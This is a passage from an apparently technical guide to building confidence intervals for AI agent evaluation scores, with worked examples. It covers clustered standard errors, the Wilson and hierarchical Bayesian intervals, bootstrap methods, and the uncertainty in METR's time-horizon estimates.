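| Test | Scores in a group | Average group size | Clustered ÷ naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 16 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 10 | 1.88 |
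| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3 | 1.10 |
| LeetCode problems | Runs on one problem | 5 | 2.05 |
| OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra | Runs on one task | 5 | 2.2 |
| Agent memory study | Runs on one fact | 10 | 1.3 |

The ratio depends on group size and the correlation within groups. If the groups were equal in size, the first three ratios would imply a ρ of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. RACE-H needs little adjustment because its groups are small and the correlation within them is weak.

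The LeetCode figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared intervals instead of standard errors, and is a median over 14 models. The design effect predicts 1.99 from their median ρ, close to the measured 2.05. They also found that the naive interval was a median of 1.96 times too *wide* for the same 99 problems, because it counts stable differences in difficulty as run noise. The OSWorld agent's ratio comes from the 4.6-point standard error calculated earlier and the naive standard error of 2.1 points.

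The last three rows group only repeated runs. For agents, Qiu's repository results come closest to a measurement by family, but they are from a single benchmark with an unusually low correlation.

### Epochs and clusters in Inspect

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls a task a "sample" and repeated runs "epochs". As UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains, the software by default averages each sample's epochs before it computes most metrics, including accuracy and the standard error. Its `stderr()` function then receives 40 task averages instead of 400 runs, so the result is already clustered by task. To cluster by family, evaluators store a family label with each sample and name it:

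```
metrics=[accuracy(), stderr(cluster="family")]
```

For the running example, the settings give these standard errors:

| Setting | Scores used | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 task averages | 3.5 points |
| `cluster` set to the task's name | 40 task averages, one per group | 3.5 points |
| `cluster` set to the family | 40 task averages in 8 groups | 5.2 points |
| Averaging over epochs turned off, no `cluster` | 400 runs | 1.5 points |

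The second setting changes nothing, because each group contains a single average. If evaluators turn off the averaging, they get the naive error bar again unless they also set `cluster`. Combining epochs differently can change the score itself. The "mode" option counts each task as its most common outcome. Only three of the 40 tasks in the example fail more than half of their runs, so the failure rate would be 7.5% instead of 10%.

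*Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for the Inspect Evals collection of ready-made tests, warns that custom metrics that read scores from a result's metadata give wrong results when there is more than one epoch. Inspect averages the main score over epochs but not the metadata. Labels such as a task's category can safely go in the metadata because they don't vary between epochs.

The `cluster` option accepts one label, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* specifies that the label comes from the sample's metadata. The label can therefore identify a task's family but not the day or server of an individual run. To cluster by both family and day, evaluators need to export the individual runs and calculate the three variances themselves.

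## Building intervals when there are few tasks or few failures

The multiplier 1.96 in the usual 95% interval relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. In clustered data the independent values are the groups, and the running example has only eight families, two of which account for 32 of the 40 failures.

### Why few groups give short error bars

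The clustered formula estimates the variance of the score from the spread of the group rates. Without the G/(G − 1) correction, the estimate is too low on average, by 12.5% with eight equal families.

The variance estimate is also noisy. Even if the families' true rates followed a normal distribution, an estimate from eight families would typically be off by about half the true variance. With 40, the typical error is less than a quarter. The intervals that miss the true rate are mostly those where the estimated variance happens to be low, and the multiplier 1.96 does not correct for this.

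Unequal groups make the problem worse, because a large group pulls the overall average towards itself and so seems to deviate less than it really does. The reliability of the results depends on how much the groups differ in size and variance, as well as on how many there are. MacKinnon therefore calls economists' earlier belief that about 42 groups were enough a severe oversimplification.

### Corrections, in order of effort

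The simplest correction is to multiply the variance estimate by G/(G − 1), or by M/(M − 1) when the groups are tasks. With groups of equal size, this removes the estimate's bias but not its noise.

The next step is to replace 1.96 with a multiplier from the *t distribution* with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the noise in the estimated variance. The multiplier is 4.30 for three groups, 2.78 for five, 2.36 for eight, 2.09 for 20 and 2.02 for 40. The running example's variance components give a standard error of 5.23 points, so its interval widens from ±10.3 to ±12.4 points and runs from −2.4% to 22.4%. A failure rate can't be negative. The impossible lower limit is a symptom of family rates that are far from normally distributed, and cutting the interval off at zero would only hide it.

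The *cluster jackknife* takes slightly more work. Evaluators leave out one group at a time and recompute the failure rate from the rest. If ȳ₍g₎ is the rate without group g, then

SE = √( (G − 1)/G × Σ_g (ȳ₍g₎ − ȳ)² )

For a plain average over equal groups, the jackknife gives the same standard error as the corrected clustered formula, 5.2 points in the running example. The two differ when groups are unequal. Suppose the first three families turn out to come from the same codebase and so form one family of 15 tasks, leaving six groups. The corrected clustered standard error is now 6.9 points. Leaving out the large family lowers the failure rate from 10% to 0.8%, and the jackknife standard error is 8.8 points. With the t multiplier for six groups, 2.57, the jackknife interval is ±22.7 points. Such a wide interval is reasonable when nearly all the failures come from one group.

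MacKinnon recommends the jackknife over the usual formula and treats close agreement between the two as a good sign. But when the groups are the same size, the two methods are mathematically guaranteed to agree, so their agreement is not evidence that either is reliable.

The jackknife isn't always reliable either. One of MacKinnon's examples is a study of 627 students in 12 classes, with a yes-or-no outcome and all the treated students in four of the classes. In four simulations with no treatment effect, the usual clustered formula with the t multiplier gave false positives 11% to 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The jackknife's false positive rate ranged from 2% to 9%.

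### Borrowing the variance from other data

A suite with only two or three groups provides little information about how groups differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data and multiplies the naive standard error by the square root of the resulting design effect. The estimate came from 15 other questions for mathematics problems made from templates, and from the published results of ten other agents and systems for SWE-bench Verified.

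When 100 mathematics problems came from only ten templates, naive 95% intervals contained the true score 54% of the time. Across the designs that concentrated the problems on fewer templates, the widened intervals contained it 93% to 98% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, they contained it 94% to 95% of the time, even when all 40 tasks came from a single repository.

The borrowed ρ describes a typical agent, but ρ varied considerably between agents. The correction also worked less well for the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

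### What simulations show about small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the coverage of several kinds of interval. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

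Errors are much larger than that average when failures are rare. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing each of 100 independent tasks, the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. In 37% of such evaluations the agent never fails, so the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues show the same zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

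Two alternatives held up for independent questions. The *Wilson interval* contains every failure rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

where p̂ is the observed rate. The standard error on the right uses the candidate rate p instead of the observed one, so it does not vanish when p̂ is zero. For 4 failures on 40 tasks with one run each, the Wilson interval is 4.0% to 23.1%, while the normal interval is 0.7% to 19.3%.

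The other alternative, a Bayesian interval, starts from a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible each failure rate is before the test, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the posterior after f failures in n tasks is Beta(1 + f, 1 + n − f). In the same example, the middle 95% of the posterior, called a *credible interval*, is 4.1% to 23.1%. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

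Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, such as several about one passage. In small samples, neither the naive nor the clustered normal interval had the right coverage. Of the methods they tested, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

This comparison favours the Bayesian model, because the simulations drew their true values from the same distributions that the model used as priors. A correctly computed credible interval is then guaranteed to have the right average coverage. In further tests with different true success rates, the grouped Bayesian model still came close to the right coverage. But the spread between groups still followed the model's assumed distribution, so these tests do not show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

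### Where the two sides agree

Miller argues for using the central limit theorem because it is flexible enough to handle independent questions, clustered questions and paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to using it for those with fewer than a few hundred, although they decline to name an exact cutoff.

For independent tasks and an observed failure rate of 10%, the two kinds of interval converge as follows:

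| Tasks | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 40 | 0.7% to 19.3% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 400 | 7.1% to 12.9% | 7.4% to 13.3% |
| 2,000 | 8.7% to 11.3% | 8.8% to 11.4% |

At 400 tasks, the choice of interval hardly matters. At a failure rate of 1%, it would take roughly ten times as many tasks for the intervals to agree as closely relative to their width, because the number of failures matters more than the number of tasks.

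For clustered data, the relevant sample size is the number of groups. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would be enough for both sides if they were independent, but they come from only 12 repositories. The evalstats package, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15 items.

Survey statisticians often adapt the Wilson interval to clustered data by replacing n with the effective sample size, which is 33 instead of 400 in the running example. With the t multiplier for eight families in place of 1.96, the interval is 3.0% to 28.6%. It stays above zero and extends further above the estimate than below it, which suits a low failure rate. It still depends on the design effect, which can be estimated only roughly from eight families.

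### A hierarchical Bayesian model

A *hierarchical* model describes the levels of the data tree directly. In its simplest form, each task has its own failure probability, and these probabilities come from a shared distribution that the model estimates:

1. The agent's failure probability on task i, pᵢ, comes from a Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ) distribution. Its mean μ is the failure rate over the population of tasks.
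2. Given pᵢ, the N runs on the task are independent, so the number of failures yᵢ follows a binomial distribution.

The *concentration* κ controls how much tasks differ. The intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(κ + 1), so κ is close to 0 for the patchy agent and infinite for the uniform one. When ρ is 0.5, κ is 1.

Averaging over the unknown pᵢ gives the *beta-binomial* distribution:

P(yᵢ) = C(N, yᵢ) × B(yᵢ + μκ, N − yᵢ + (1 − μ)κ) / B(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

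Here C(N, yᵢ) is the number of ways to choose which runs fail, and B is the beta function, which standard software provides. The product of P(yᵢ) over all tasks measures how well a given μ and κ fit the results.

Bowyer and colleagues compute the interval by drawing 10,000 pairs of μ and κ from their priors and weighting each pair by that product. They then resample the pairs in proportion to their weights and take the middle 95% of the μ values. This takes a fraction of a second.

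Their priors make all values of μ equally likely and give κ an exponential distribution with mean 1. For the running example's 40 task results, with families ignored for now, this model gives an interval of roughly 6% to 20%, compared with 2.9% to 17.1% for the t interval. The Bayesian interval is higher because a suite can easily miss the few tasks on which an agent fails often, so a true rate well above the observed 10% is more plausible than one equally far below it.

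#### How tasks borrow strength

The model also improves the estimates for single tasks. If μ and κ are known, the best estimate of the failure probability on task i is

(yᵢ + κμ)/(N + κ)

This is the failure rate the task would have if the agent had made κ extra runs at the average rate. With μ = 0.1 and κ = 1, a task with ten failures in ten runs gets an estimate of 92%, and one with no failures gets 0.9%. With only two runs per task, two failures give 70% and no failures give 3.3%. The fewer runs a task has, the more its estimate depends on the other tasks' results, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. A larger κ means that tasks differ less. With κ = 9, ten failures in ten runs would give an estimate of only 57%.

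#### When the prior matters

With forty tasks, the data outweigh most reasonable priors on κ. Raising the prior mean of κ from 1 to 10 lowers the upper end of the example's interval by only about a point.

With five tasks, the prior has much more influence. Suppose an agent attempts each of five tasks ten times and fails 10% of all runs. The standard error is 5.1 points if ρ is 0.05 and 9.9 points if ρ is 0.5. These values of ρ are hard to tell apart with only five tasks, so the prior largely determines the width of the interval.

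The prior used by Bowyer and colleagues puts 95% of its probability on values of ρ between 0.21 and 0.98. This range is reasonable for repeated runs of the same task, where measured values have mostly been between 0.3 and 0.93. The prior would be a poor choice for tasks from the same repository, because Qiu's median ρ of 0.034 corresponds to a κ of about 28, which the prior practically rules out. With few repositories, the intervals would be much too wide.

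The same concern applies to the running example's families. A full model needs a third level, in which each family has its own average and its tasks vary around that average. Software can fit such a model to eight families, but evaluators should repeat the analysis with at least one other plausible prior for the spread between families. If the conclusion changes, it depends more on the prior than on the data.

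### More flexible models

A single beta distribution may not fit a suite in which most tasks are easy and a few are nearly impossible. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a mixture of up to four beta distributions. It fits the mixture by maximum likelihood and chooses the number of distributions using a standard criterion that penalises extra ones.

Their main purpose is to predict results for more runs than the evaluators made. In the running example, 28 of the 40 tasks had no failures in ten runs. Treating the observed rates as exact would give the agent a 70% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row on a randomly chosen task. A beta distribution with μ = 0.1 and κ = 1 gives 62%, because it allows for a small chance of failure on some tasks with ten successes.

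On a set of 3,600 science questions with five trials each, the mixture model reduced the average error of such 60-trial predictions from 13.7 points to 1.4. On mathematics benchmarks with 30 to 53 tasks, the remaining errors were about 5 to 7 points. The direct estimate was more accurate when the evaluators had run as many trials as the measure required.

Tironi and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, which were 25 to 30 points wide with five trials on each of 30 problems from AIME, the school mathematics competition. The intervals contained the reference value for all 20 models, but the reference values came from 80 trials on the same 30 problems. Intervals wide enough to allow for new problems should nearly always contain such a value, so the result is weak evidence of coverage for new problems. The intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which is doubtful with 30 tasks.

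Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute present a more general framework in *HiBayES* (2025). It models the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), and can include several levels of grouping and factors such as the amount of reasoning an agent does. They recommend it especially for agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. The statistical model's estimate of overall performance lies midway between these two scores, and its interval includes both. A t interval based on two domains would be too wide to be useful because its multiplier is 12.7, so the prior must supply most of the precision.

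That prior also assumes domains differ little, with a typical spread of about 0.1 in log-odds, whereas the observed gap is about 1.8. With thousands of items, the data outweigh this assumption in the separate domain estimates. If the spread were 0.1 and each domain had only 20 items, a domain's own results would have at most about 5% of the weight in its estimate. Luettgau and colleagues advise evaluators to simulate data from the prior before fitting the model, which can reveal such assumptions.

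Evaluators can also use a statistical model to pool data across agents. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes *generalized linear mixed models*, which jointly estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. With 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the plain averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and NIST says the method works when evaluators specify the statistical model well.

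### Choosing an interval and checking it

| Data | A defensible 95% interval for new tasks |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of similar groups, with failures spread over many of them | Clustered standard error × 1.96 |
| Dozens of similar groups, with failures in many of them | Corrected clustered standard error × t |
| Groups of very different sizes | Cluster jackknife × t |
| Independent tasks with one run each | Wilson or simple Bayesian interval |
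| Few groups, or failures in only a few groups | Hierarchical model under several priors |
| Two or three groups | Variance borrowed from similar data, or no claim beyond those groups |

The boundaries between these cases are judgements. Evaluators can test a choice with a simulation that resembles their own data, as MacKinnon recommends. For the running example, it would work like this:

1. Keep the real structure of 8 families, 5 tasks per family and 10 runs per task.
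2. Choose a true failure rate, such as 10%, and draw random family rates, task rates and run outcomes with the estimated variance components.
3. Compute each candidate interval from the simulated outcomes.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each interval contains 10%.

Ten thousand repetitions are enough to estimate coverage to within about half a percentage point. Evaluators don't know the true failure rate, ρ or distribution of difficulty, so they should repeat the exercise with other assumptions about each. In MacKinnon's example with the 12 classes, the jackknife's error rate changed with the assumed correlation.

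If the patchy agent attempts 40 new, independent tasks, no simulation is needed because the number of tasks it fails follows a binomial distribution. Despite the t interval's larger multiplier, the normal and t intervals both contain the true rate when the agent fails two to nine tasks, which happens 91.4% of the time. The Wilson interval, with each task counted once, contains the true rate 94.3% of the time.

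When the t interval misses the true failure rate, it usually makes the agent look safer than it is. The interval lies entirely below the true rate in 8.0% of evaluations and entirely above it in only 0.5%.

With few families, a larger multiplier may not be enough. If an agent always failed on a tenth of families and never on the rest, 43% of suites with eight families would contain no failures. In those suites, the clustered standard error and the interval's width would both be zero, whatever the multiplier.

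## Using the bootstrap and knowing where it fails

The intervals so far are for average failure rates. There is usually no simple formula for the standard error of a more complicated statistic, such as the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%. Evaluators can instead use the *bootstrap*, which draws many artificial datasets from the observed one, recalculates the statistic in each, and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

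### An example with six tasks

Suppose an agent attempts six tasks ten times each. It fails four runs of task 1, two runs of task 2 and none of the others, so its failure rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. A bootstrap by task has four steps:

1. Draw six tasks at random from the six, putting each one back after drawing it, so that a task can come up more than once.
2. Average the failure rates of the drawn tasks.
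3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the standard deviation of these averages as the standard error. For a 95% interval, cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. The result is a *percentile interval*.

One draw might contain tasks 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, with an average of 16.7%. Another might contain tasks 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 6, with an average of 3.3%. Six tasks allow only 46,656 different draws, so a program can go through all of them. The standard error is 6.2 points and the percentile interval is 0% to 23.3%. The t interval for the same data is −7.6% to 27.6%. A percentile interval never includes a negative failure rate, because no resample can have one.

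### What to resample

The program above keeps each task's ten runs together. If it instead drew 60 single runs from the pool of 60, each draw would be a failure with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The standard error would be √(0.09/60), or 3.9 points. This is the same as the naive standard error, so bootstrapping does not by itself account for the grouping of runs by task.

A program can also keep the six tasks fixed and redraw ten runs within each, which estimates the error for the fixed-suite target. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) does the equivalent for an image benchmark, redrawing the test items within each task, so its intervals cover new items from the same tasks but not new tasks.

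The *hierarchical bootstrap* resamples level by level. It draws families, then tasks within each drawn family, then runs within each drawn task. For the running example's results, the versions give these standard errors:

| What the program redraws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Single runs from one pool | 1.5 points |
| Runs within each of the 40 tasks | 1.0 points |
| Whole tasks | 3.5 points |
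| Tasks, then runs | 3.6 points |
| Whole families | 4.9 points |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 5.7 points |

The corrected clustered formula gives 5.2 points by family. Redrawing whole families gives too little and redrawing all three levels gives too much.

### Why redrawing the runs counts their noise twice

It seems natural that a method should redraw runs if it is to include run noise. But the observed task rates already contain that noise, so redrawing whole tasks is enough. With M independent tasks and N runs each, the calculation goes as follows:

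1. When the program redraws only tasks, each drawn rate comes from the M observed rates. Their variance is Σᵢ(ȳᵢ − ȳ)²/M, and the average of M draws has that variance divided by M. Its expected value is (M − 1)/M × [τ²/M + σ²/(MN)]. Apart from the factor (M − 1)/M, this is the correct variance, including the run term.
2. Now let the program also redraw N runs within each drawn task. A redrawn run of task i has variance ȳᵢ(1 − ȳᵢ). Averaging N of them divides this by N, and averaging over M tasks divides it by M.
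3. The average of ȳᵢ(1 − ȳᵢ) over tasks has an expected value of σ²(N − 1)/N. It falls short of σ² because ȳᵢ comes from the same runs.
4. Redrawing the runs therefore adds σ²(N − 1)/(MN²) to the variance.

The extra term is zero with one run per task, because there is only one run to draw. It is largest with two runs per task, where (N − 1)/N² is 1/4, and that factor falls to 0.09 with ten. In the running example, ignoring families, the term adds 0.3 points to the standard error at two runs per task and about 0.1 points at ten. The uniform agent's variance is all run noise, so the term nearly doubles it at ten runs per task.

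Redrawing tasks within families has the same effect one level up. When bootstrapping an average, evaluators should redraw whole groups at the highest level they sampled and keep the contents of each group unchanged.

Redrawing runs can also shift the estimate itself. For a task with nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 (the probability that five attempts all succeed) is 0.5. In redrawn runs, the same success can appear several times, which raises the average estimate to 0.59. Redrawing whole tasks with their runs intact avoids this.

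### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap underestimates the variance by a factor of (M − 1)/M, or (G − 1)/G for families, which makes the standard error 9% too small with six groups and 1% too small with 40. Unlike an interval that uses the t multiplier, a percentile interval also makes no allowance for noise in the estimated variance. If group rates followed a normal distribution, a 95% percentile interval would contain the true rate about 87% of the time with six groups, 89% with eight and 94% with 40. Coverage is lower when group rates are skewed. When the patchy agent attempts 40 new tasks, the percentile interval contains the true rate 91.4% of the time, no better than the normal interval.

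MacKinnon advises against taking the bootstrap's standard error at face value and prefers to bootstrap the t-statistic. For each resample, this is the difference between the resampled and original averages divided by the resample's own standard error. The quantiles of these ratios replace 1.96. But simulations have found that redrawing whole clusters often works poorly, partly because the total amount of data changes between resamples when clusters differ in size. Rare failures can also leave the ratio undefined. In the six-task example, 8.8% of resamples contain no failures and so have a standard error of zero.

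If the agent never failed in the original data, no bootstrap resample contains a failure, so the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%, whether there were 40 runs or 4,000. For 40 independent tasks, each run once with no failures, a Wilson interval would extend from 0% to 8.8%.

A bootstrap resample cannot contain a kind of task that the suite lacks. If no task involves a hostile user, for example, the bootstrap cannot estimate how often hostile users would make the agent fail.

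The bootstrap can similarly miss variance from shared conditions. Suppose all 40 tasks use the same ten environment seeds and one seed is unusually hard. A program that redraws whole tasks gives that seed the same weight in every resample, so its effect on the average hardly varies. To measure the variance from seeds, the program has to redraw the ten seeds, keeping the results of all 40 tasks under each seed together. As in two-way clustering, evaluators can then add the variance from redrawing tasks to the variance from redrawing seeds and subtract the variance from redrawing single runs. With two seeds, the factor (M − 1)/M is one-half, so the bootstrap badly underestimates the seed variance. With only one seed or one day of testing, it cannot estimate the variance between seeds or days.

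The standard bootstrap fails for some statistics even with plenty of groups. *Isotonic regression*, for example, fits a curve that may have any shape as long as it never rises, which is a reasonable way to model success falling with task length. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, points out that the standard bootstrap does not give valid intervals for such curves even with unlimited data. It instead draws fewer observations than the dataset contains, n^(2/3) rather than n, which would be about 37 for 228 tasks.

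### Flipping signs instead of redrawing groups

The *wild cluster bootstrap* keeps every group in every resample and randomly reverses the direction of its deviation. For the running example's eight families, it tests whether a true failure rate of, say, 25% is compatible with the results:

1. Subtract 25% from each family's failure rate. The deviations are +15, −1, −13, −23, −23, −25, −25 and −25 points.
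2. For each family, toss a coin to decide whether to keep the deviation's sign or reverse it.
3. Calculate the t-statistic from the new deviations.
4. Repeat, and count how often the result is at least as far from zero as the real t-statistic.

Eight families have only 256 possible patterns of signs. For a rate of 25%, ten of these patterns give a result at least as extreme as the real one. That is a P value of 3.9%, so the test rejects 25% at the usual 5% level. It doesn't reject 20%, which has a P value of 12.5%. Testing every possible rate and keeping those not rejected gives an interval of 0% to 22%. This is close to the t interval of −2.4% to 22.4%, but without the impossible negative rates.

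Every resample contains all the families, so the amount of data no longer varies. MacKinnon finds that the method often works better than redrawing clusters, and that newer variants, which adjust the deviations using the cluster jackknife, generally improve on the original. It also takes little enough computation that software can run 99,999 repetitions in most cases.

The bootstrap has limits similar to those of other clustered methods. With five families there are 32 sign patterns, and at least two of them always match the real result: the real pattern and its mirror image. The P value therefore cannot fall below 2/32, or 6.25%, and a 95% interval would include every rate. Random multipliers other than plus and minus one may work better for very few clusters. If the agent never fails, all eight deviations are equal and the P value is 0.8% for any rate above zero, so the interval again contains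 only 0%.

Flipping signs also treats deviations of 15 points upwards and downwards as equally likely, but no family can be 15 points below a true failure rate of 10%. MacKinnon warns that very unequal clusters remain a problem here too.

### METR's time horizons

METR uses the hierarchical bootstrap for a statistic that is much harder to handle with a formula. Its time horizon comes from a curve fitted to an agent's results on about 230 tasks in about 80 families. If t is the time a skilled human needs for a task, METR models the agent's chance of success as

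p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Each task's weight in the fit is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which reduces the influence of large families.

To compute the interval, a program resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, recalculating the weights and refitting the curve each time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, used 10,000 resamples. Each model has typically made 8 attempts at each task, although METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the number as 6.

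The choice of tasks matters much more than the number of attempts. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time overall, these proportions imply an intraclass correlation of at least about two-thirds. Redrawing the attempts probably makes METR's intervals too wide, as it would for an average, but only slightly.

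METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's note on the method's limits, 2.5% of the resamples gave a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes because they happened to contain harder tasks. The note's author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6's interval is wider still, running from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks and to the model's success on most of the suite. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper end comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

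The number of families overstates how much information we have about such a model. Any one of 80 families is missing from about 37% of resamples and appears at least twice in 26%. For an agent that solves nearly all the short tasks, most of these changes barely affect the horizon, but adding or removing a family of long tasks can move it by hours. Critics made a similar point about the original suite, which had only 14 tasks that took humans between one and four hours, the range where the best models' horizons mostly fell in 2025.

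Trends in horizon are more precise than the horizons of single models. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a bootstrap interval of 166 to 240 days. Models tend to succeed on the same tasks, so a suite with unusually easy tasks raises all their horizons together but changes the slope of the trend much less. For the same reason, comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than either model's interval suggests, and paired resampling can show this.

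METR has tried to reduce task uncertainty by adding tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite in January, the new horizons generally fell within the old intervals. This is encouraging but weak evidence of good coverage, because the intervals were wide and the two suites overlapped. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on public models, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

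New long tasks take a lot of work to make. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post calling for a larger suite, estimated that the existing human timings, which are still incomplete, had taken several researcher-years.

### What METR's intervals leave out

The bootstrap refits the same statistical model in every resample, so it doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the choice of model. In March 2026, METR fitted a range of alternative curves to Opus 4.6's results and got 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most reasonable choices lowered recent AI models' horizons, by up to 35%, but generally left them inside the bootstrap intervals.

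In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon estimated from the standard curve fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's results were now strictly better. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too shallow, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

An estimate can change a lot and still stay inside such a wide interval, and several changes in the same direction can add up. When METR used only private tasks and corrected for noise in the human completion times, four versions of the model gave estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. These estimates are right at the lower end of the interval and less than half the headline estimate.

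The correction for human times is very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, but its intervals treat the recorded lengths as exact. Where no human finished a task, METR relies on a researcher's estimate. In the discussion under *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks have human timings.

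*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty, which widened the intervals for single horizons by 14%. That figure assumes the errors are mostly independent across tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's noise correction lowers those of recent models. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

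Equal proportional increases in human time may not mean equal increases in difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship in METR's statistical model with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Bootstrapping the tasks and refitting the straight line would not show this.

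The choice of model matters most for forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves that describe the existing data about equally well. The 95% interval for when horizons reach one month is March 2028 to May 2029 with steady exponential growth, and March 2027 to October 2028 with accelerating growth. A METR researcher replied that most of the alternatives would probably fit worse on data going back to 2019. The post's author refitted all four curves to the full data and found little change.

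In the same post, the statistician argued that METR's horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. METR's researchers replied that fitting one curve through all tasks of each length already reflects that variation, and the statistician admitted misdescribing the method. The statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

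Finally, the intervals apply only to tasks like those in the suite, which are mostly self-contained software and research problems. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. None of the suite's tasks involves interacting with a person, so resampling them can't show how agents would do on work that requires it.

### When to use the bootstrap

For a plain average over equal-sized groups, such as tasks with the same number of runs, the bootstrap has no advantage over the ordinary standard error formula. Redrawing whole tasks converges on the formula's result multiplied by √((M − 1)/M), where M is the number of tasks, which makes the standard error too small. Evaluators can get a better answer from the formula, with a t multiplier or a Bayesian model when there are few tasks.

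The bootstrap is useful when no simple formula captures how a statistic depends on the data. In METR's horizon, for example, each task's influence depends on its length, its family's size and the slope of the fitted curve. An agent's rank on a leaderboard is another example, and Longjohn and colleagues bootstrap a leaderboard of 16 image models. For such statistics, evaluators should redraw whole task families and repeat every later step of the analysis, including any weighting, in each resample. They should also refit the original data with at least one other plausible model and report the range of those estimates beside the bootstrap interval.

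## Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Evaluators often run two agents on the same tasks to find out which is better. Subtracting one failure rate from the other cancels the difficulty that the agents share, but their separate error bars don't reflect this. Evaluators have to calculate the standard error of the difference from the agents' differences on individual tasks.

### The paired standard error

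Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two agents' observed failure rates on task i. The *paired difference* on that task is dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, and the average of these differences, d̄, is the gap between the agents' overall failure rates. Its standard error comes from the ordinary formula for an average of M numbers:

SE = √( Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (M(M − 1)) )

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. For agents A and B, that gives

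Var(d̄) = [τ_A² + τ_B² − 2Cov(p_A, p_B)]/M + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(MN)

Here p_A and p_B are the agents' true failure probabilities on the same task. Their covariance reflects shared task difficulty, which cancels in the difference between the agents. The run term has no covariance to subtract because the agents' runs are independent.

If both agents have the same τ² and σ², and r is the correlation between their true task rates, the formula becomes

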